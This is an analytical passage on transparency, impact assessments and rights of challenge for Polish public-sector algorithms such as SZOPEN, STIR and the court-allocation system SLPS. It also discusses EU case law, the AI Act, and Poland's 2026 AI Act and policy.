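Governments have a good reason to hide some details of fraud controls. If a tax office inspects every refund claim above 50,000 zlotys and publishes the threshold, dishonest companies will claim 49,000. The same office could safely disclose that it uses software to select claims, what kinds of data the software uses, and how a company can challenge an inspection.

Škop and colleagues make a similar distinction for SZOPEN, a Polish system for collecting unpaid tax, which the Finance Minister was developing in 2023. The ministry planned for SZOPEN to use AI, search the land and vehicle registers for a debtor's property, look for bank accounts and an employer, and automatically seize money in accounts. It did not explain whether an official would check a seizure before it happened. A mistake could leave someone without money for rent, so the researchers wanted as much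 transparency as possible and a way to identify who was responsible. They accepted that the authorities could let only a limited group of people see information that would help dishonest taxpayers cheat the system, provided that specialised outside experts could examine it fully.

The compromise is sensible, but much depends on details the researchers leave open, such as who would choose the experts and whether the experts could publish their findings. The case for secrecy is also weaker for SZOPEN than for a program that looks for fraud. SZOPEN's main task is to find the property of people whose debts the state already knows about, and the researchers had already published the list of registers it would search. A debtor would be more likely to exploit the timing of the searches or gaps in them.

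Poland's STIR system, which analyses bank transactions for signs of tax fraud, shows how secret a system can be without such a condition. Škop and colleagues noted in 2019 that the law that created STIR keeps its algorithm from the public for security reasons. According to AI Equilibrium, the authorities can use STIR to freeze an account for 72 hours without warning and then extend the freeze to three months, and the Supreme Audit Office has never audited the algorithm. The finance ministry and the clearing house that runs the system would not discuss it with Watchdog Polska.

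Security is a weaker justification for secrecy in local government. The town of Konstancin-Jeziorna told Watchdog Polska that even the names of its AI tools were exempt from disclosure because they might matter for cybersecurity. In February 2026, an administrative court ordered the town to deal with the request. The tools were the video editor CapCut, Adobe Photoshop and eSesja, none of which the town used to protect its computers.

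The Internal Security Agency had a stronger case. It argued that any answer could expose its methods. If it refused only when it had something to hide, a refusal would reveal that it did, so it has reason to refuse either way. Zemełka therefore can't infer from the refusal that the agency may use AI, on the grounds that it would otherwise have had nothing to hide. He also proposes an independent body that could quickly check whether a refusal was justified, which would help to separate the agency's case from the town's without a lawsuit for each.

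Municipal companies preferred to cite trade secrets. Kraków's waterworks replied that the information was strategic and that its misuse could cause the company disproportionate harm. Zemełka objects that such companies have a privileged position in their local market and face little competition. This is a good answer to a company that won't say whether it uses AI, but it doesn't refute a software supplier's claim that its own code is a trade secret, which is why the contract with the supplier matters so much.

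### Whether publication changes anything

Very few citizens can read source code, so Izdebski's proposals rely on experts to read it for them. One competent reader who finds an error can tell everyone else. But in 2021 Škop and colleagues wrote that civil society organisations had so far been silent in the debate on algorithms, partly because they lacked technical expertise and money. Two years later, the researchers were still calling for training for activists, journalists and academics. Without it, the files in the second layer could go unread.

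In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, Smith (2025), a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, argues more broadly that governments treat the trouble with automated decisions as a lack of information and so offer explanations. An explanation of why a program refused someone a benefit can satisfy a formal requirement without revealing where the data came from, what the supplier stood to gain or whether the design was biased. Suppliers also withhold information as trade secrets. Several organisations are usually involved in the system, so finding the error may not identify anyone who must answer for it. Officials may also come to treat completed paperwork as proof that they have obeyed the law.

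Much of this criticism concerns explanations of individual decisions, but the 2023 proposals go well beyond those. They cover the data and the maker of the whole system, and they require the notice to identify who is responsible. Contract clauses could also prevent some of the secrecy that Smith describes. Her point about paperwork is harder to answer. The Polish justice ministry has updated its description of SLPS for years while withholding the code, and an office could similarly fill in a register entry while withholding important information.

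Published information can also fail to reach the people it concerns. Katowice uses software that continuously analyses video from its street cameras and alerts an operator to events it classes as potentially dangerous. The city left the system out of its first answer to Watchdog Polska and later explained that the information was already in its official online bulletin, which few people who walk past the cameras are likely to have read.

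Watchdog Polska wants authorities to label decisions and letters that they prepared with AI. Recipients would then know to ask how the system worked or request a human check. In its opinion, the group first asks for a label whenever AI took part to any extent, but later only when AI could have mattered to the content, the course of the case or the citizen's situation. The narrower rule is better. If nearly half of officials already use generative AI, the broader one could put the label on so many routine letters that people would stop noticing it.

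Smith accepts transparency but also wants governments to involve citizens when introducing these systems and to set up public monitoring with real power. Izdebski and his co-authors had been asking for citizen involvement and outside audits since 2019.

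## Assessment, consultation and the right to challenge a decision

Publishing a program's rules helps people already affected by its decisions. Izdebski also wants authorities to assess a program and consult outsiders before using it.

### Impact assessments

In his 2019 article for Apolitical, Izdebski proposed an algorithmic impact assessment, modelled on the assessment of likely effects that a government usually has to write when it proposes a law. The institution responsible for a tool would have to show that it needs the tool, describe the effect on citizens' rights, define the risks and explain how it will evaluate the results. The joint recommendations that Škop and colleagues issued in May 2019 only name such assessments in a list, so the fuller version is Izdebski's own.

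For the hypothetical nursery program, the city would first have to explain why clerks with a spreadsheet could not do the job. When officials then considered rights, they might notice that extra points for two working parents put single parents at a disadvantage. They would list double-counted sibling points as a risk, and clerks could evaluate the program by recalculating a hundred applications by hand.

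Whether software is needed matters even when it is accurate. *Good standards in the management of artificial intelligence systems and automatic decision-making* (Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Macyszyn, 2022) describes a Google system that Thailand's health ministry used to detect eye disease. The system was extremely accurate, but it produced a backlog of referrals for patients who would have had to travel across the country for a second examination. Health care got worse, which tests of the software's accuracy would not have predicted.

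By March 2023, Škop and colleagues wanted Poland to require an assessment before any automated system that affects people's rights and obligations goes into use. The assessment would have to cover the risk of discrimination, and they singled out tools for courts and prosecutors. Making it compulsory makes sense because an office with a weak case for its software is the least likely to assess it voluntarily. Discrimination deserves separate attention because a program can be right on average and still treat one group worse, as the Austrian employment service's program did with women.

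A ministry that wants a law has an incentive to assess it favourably, but the draft then goes to parliament, where opponents can challenge the assessment. A software purchase usually has no such stage, so its assessment needs outside review even more.

### The questionnaire applied to SLPS

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Paszcza, 2023), published by the Moje Państwo Foundation, turned the idea into a form for Polish public bodies, drawing on Canadian and Dutch models. Izdebski did not co-write it, but he later endorsed the approach in *Państwo podmiotowej cyfryzacji* (November 2023), a Fundacja Batorego paper on digital policy that he wrote with six others. That paper called for compulsory human rights assessments of public technology projects and cited the form as an example.

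Officials complete the form's fourteen sections and then assign the system one of three impact levels, which determines the safeguards. The form did not exist when the Ministry of Justice was preparing SLPS, the program that selects judges by lot, but the audit and the surveys contain enough information to answer some of its questions truthfully.

| Matter covered by the form | Answer for SLPS at the end of 2017 |
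|---|---|
| Legal basis | A ministerial regulation of 28 December 2017, for a launch in January |
| Alternatives to software | Courts already held draws that the parties could attend in the gravest criminal cases |
| Public values at risk | Openness, because nobody can watch a draw inside a computer |
| Rights affected | The right to a fair trial |
| Risks and precautions | Wrong loads could distort the draw, and the ministry had not completed full security tests |
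| Consultation | The ministry had left out consultation with judges |
| Public access to the source code | None |

Writing this down would have shown before the launch that tests and consultation were missing. Like the published description, it would not have revealed the miscalculated absence factor. But the form also requires testing before use and continuous monitoring afterwards, which might have caught the error.

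Choosing a level is harder than it looks. The foundation's example of level 1, for systems with negligible impact, is a program that distributes citizens' requests among officials according to time and workload. SLPS does something very similar with court cases, so a ministry could have hastily assigned it to level 1, but its bearing on the right to a fair trial suggests a higher level.

Level 3 is for systems whose harmful effects are difficult to reverse, and it requires a human to make the final decision. Requiring this for SLPS would defeat the system's purpose, which is to stop officials from choosing the judge. Level 2 fits better, and it requires an outside audit with published results and an explanation of an individual decision if the citizen requests one. Under that rule, the defendant from Zamość who lost in the Lublin court in 2026 could have asked, without relying on the Act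 on access to public information, how the program drew his judge.

A determined ministry could still have rated its own system favourably. Several questions can be answered with just a yes or no, including whether anyone has considered the risks. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues would prefer an independent public body to do the assessment, but Poland had none, so they left it to the institution that wants the system. As a partial remedy, they note that a completed form would usually be public information and recommend posting it online, where judges could have disputed the ministry's answers.

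### Whom to consult, and when

The surveys recommend consultation from the planning stage onwards. Once a city has signed a contract, every change to the program costs money, and officials have a reason to defend what they bought. In his 2019 article, Izdebski wanted human rights organisations to contribute their knowledge of discrimination and social inclusion. He also wanted help from civic tech groups, which build software for public benefit.

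In 2021, Škop and colleagues added a proposal for a national expert group, with members from the legislature, civil society, business and universities, that would advise parliament and public bodies but have no vote. They also wanted a legal framework that gives civil society organisations and academics a role in monitoring, and public debates that include the media and ordinary citizens. The 2023 paper from Fundacja Batorego is more specific about who should take part in an assessment, listing expert organisations and representatives of the people the system may affect.

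These people know different things. Judges could have told the Ministry of Justice, without reading any code, how colleagues take over cases as substitutes, which is where SLPS went badly wrong in autumn 2018. Parents could also object to the nursery points without reading code.

A Czech case shows how consulting academics can help. Candidates for president can qualify by collecting 50,000 signatures, and the Interior Ministry checks two random batches of 8,500. Before the 2013 election, it picked whole sheets at random and took every signature on them. Signatures on one sheet often come from the same place and collector, so errors cluster, and a few bad sheets can distort the result. Škop and colleagues report that independent research found the selection was not random and had most likely affected who could stand. A court nevertheless found the procedure good enough. The flaw was visible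 in the procedure itself, so the ministry could have prevented the dispute by consulting a statistician beforehand.

Small organisations may not be able to do this work. In 2023, Škop and colleagues found that Polish NGOs largely lacked the skills and money even to run training on automated decisions. The training they were offered mostly covered cybersecurity or disinformation. According to the paper from Fundacja Batorego, business representatives dominate the government's advisory bodies, while groups that speak for welfare recipients, refugees or workers have the most trouble paying for experts. The paper proposes competitive public grants, funded partly by a tax on large technology companies.

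Funding would help organisations hire the skills they lack, as Moje Państwo did when it asked an engineer for an opinion on the SLPS algorithm. But a group that depends on a ministry's grants may hesitate to criticise that ministry's software, so someone else should award the grants. Realistically, most small organisations would explain how a system affects their members and leave the code to specialists.

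### Audit and oversight

In 2021, Škop and colleagues also proposed a public body that would monitor and audit government algorithms and report every year on their use and abuse. Under the proposal, every institution that uses information technology would have at least two people trained in the subject. An office without them would struggle to complete an impact assessment or understand an audit. A 2022 study cited in the third survey found that 59 per cent of the Polish cities it covered gave their employees IT training.

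Hungary illustrates how little a promise of oversight can achieve. Its 2020 AI strategy, which a ministry prepared with a coalition of mainly industrial members, provided for an ethics body that would write rules. In 2023, Škop and colleagues found no news of those rules and doubted whether the coalition was still active.

Among the court systems they described, they thought only Kosovo's had systematic and independent oversight of its case allocation software. The Norwegian Judicial Administration monitors the project, receives annual audit reports and gives expert advice, and Norway's foreign ministry helps to pay for the project. The monitor is therefore independent of Kosovo's courts but has some interest in the project's success. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had no such stake in SLPS, but it examines software only occasionally.

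### The human in the process

The 2019 recommendations include guidelines that explain how algorithms work and a "review and remedy system", but describe neither in detail. In his article, Izdebski asked for "effective means of legal protection". Neither the article nor the joint surveys expressly contain a demand for a right to explanation, meaning a person's right to learn how a system contributed to a decision about them.

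A parent who may appeal against a nursery ranking but cannot learn where the points came from has little to argue. In *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, Szot (2025) argues that, where officials have discretion, the right to appeal is paralysed if nobody can explain the AI system, and that authorities should have to meet a minimum standard when they give reasons.

Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues claimed in 2022 that Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation. The article restricts significant decisions made solely by software, but it does not mention explanations. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention and contest the result. The 2019 survey team thought even this protection seldom applied, because a human usually took part in the decision.

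The EU Court of Justice has since made that reading harder to defend. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, someone who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had calculated their score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that people would lose the protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

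Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how far the official relies on the software, and a signature at the end of the process is no longer enough to keep a system outside it. ZUS, the Polish social insurance institution, says that a chief medical examiner, rather than its scoring software, chooses which sick notes to investigate. If examiners nearly always followed the score, the score might count as a decision in the court's sense, though ZUS could still reply that an inspection alone does not significantly affect the patient. To test ZUS's claim about the examiner, an outsider would need to know how often examiners depart from the score, and an impact assessment would be a good place to publish that figure.

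The third survey also includes Hungarian systems that make decisions before any human is involved. Police software can issue a traffic fine automatically in clear cases, and an administrator checks it afterwards. Since 2016, Hungarian law has allowed automatic decisions in simple matters if the authority has all the data, no discretion is needed and there is no opposing party. Most of these decisions concern subsidies or documents such as parking permits. Article 22 permits them if the law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Police fines may come under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction.

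In February 2025, the court decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The judges found a right to explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The customer was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data the company had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the customer's right to information against the company's interest in secrecy.

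For a nursery place, the explanation might be that the child received 20 points, that the last child admitted had 25, and that a sibling at the nursery would have raised the total to 30. Most parents would find this more useful than the source code. But neither this explanation nor a description of the algorithm would reveal double-counted sibling points, so the judgment complements Izdebski's demand for openness but cannot replace it.

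The GDPR would help the defendant from Zamość very little, because SLPS uses data about judges, not about him. Other law can sometimes fill such gaps. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues describe a 2020 Dutch court ruling against SyRI, a system that suggested people for welfare fraud investigations. Although officials made the decisions, the court found that the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

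### The AI Act and simpler programs

The EU's AI Act covers some of the remaining cases. Under Article 86, a person may ask an authority to explain the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if an official made the final decision, so the person does not have to show that the decision was "solely" automated.

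Article 27 requires public authorities to assess how most high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how humans will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

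The assessment covers the rights and risks in Izdebski's 2019 model. It does not require an authority to show that it needs the system, so an office could complete it without considering whether a clerk with a spreadsheet could do the same work. The Act's recitals, which explain it but impose no duties, suggest involving affected groups and civil society where appropriate. The 2023 paper that Izdebski co-signed treats their participation as indispensable.

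The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also gave authorities more time by postponing the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for benefits and school admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same list, so citizens can hardly count on it before December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use.

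The Act's scope matters more to Izdebski's argument than its delay. In 2023, Škop and colleagues objected that many simpler algorithms strongly affect citizens' rights and obligations but fall outside the Act, and that Poland had no plans to regulate them. They were right about the scope, since the final text's recitals exclude systems that, like SLPS, only carry out rules written by people.

Fixed rules are easier to check than a model that has learned from data, and a full assessment of every spreadsheet would create too much paperwork for small towns. These are reasonable grounds for lighter duties rather than exclusion, but they assume that people outside the office can see the rules. For almost four years, nobody outside the ministry could check the rules SLPS used. The Moje Państwo form is a better way to limit paperwork because it sorts systems by their effect on people. A program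 that distributes routine letters would need few safeguards, while one that denies benefits would need many, whether or not it used AI.

### Poland's AI law and policy

Poland's legislation follows the narrower approach. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed an Act on AI systems on 11 June 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026) reported that the Act creates a supervisory commission and lets citizens complain about breaches of the AI rules. President Karol Nawrocki signed it on 24 July, according to Rzeczpospolita. When the government approved the bill, TVP Info reported that the commission would be able to inspect companies and institutions that use AI.

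This comes fairly close to the oversight body that the second survey recommended in 2021. However, a person who has lost a benefit would still have to challenge the decision itself, because a complaint about a breach is not an appeal. Article 1 of the Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) also ties supervision to the scope of the EU regulation. Someone who suspects an error in SLPS will presumably still have to rely on the courts and the Supreme Audit Office.

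The government's AI policy to 2030 is taking longer, and was still a draft when Watchdog Polska gave its opinion on it in May 2026. The Polish Information Processing Society had submitted comments in July 2025 (Andrukiewicz, Kosobudzki and colleagues, 2025, *Formularz zgłaszania uwag*). Izdebski's proposals from 2019 to 2023 predate both the draft and the Act. In the November 2023 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that the existing policy had identified the right areas for action but needed revision to deal with generative AI. They wanted public bodies to tell citizens about automated decision-making systems as well as AI.
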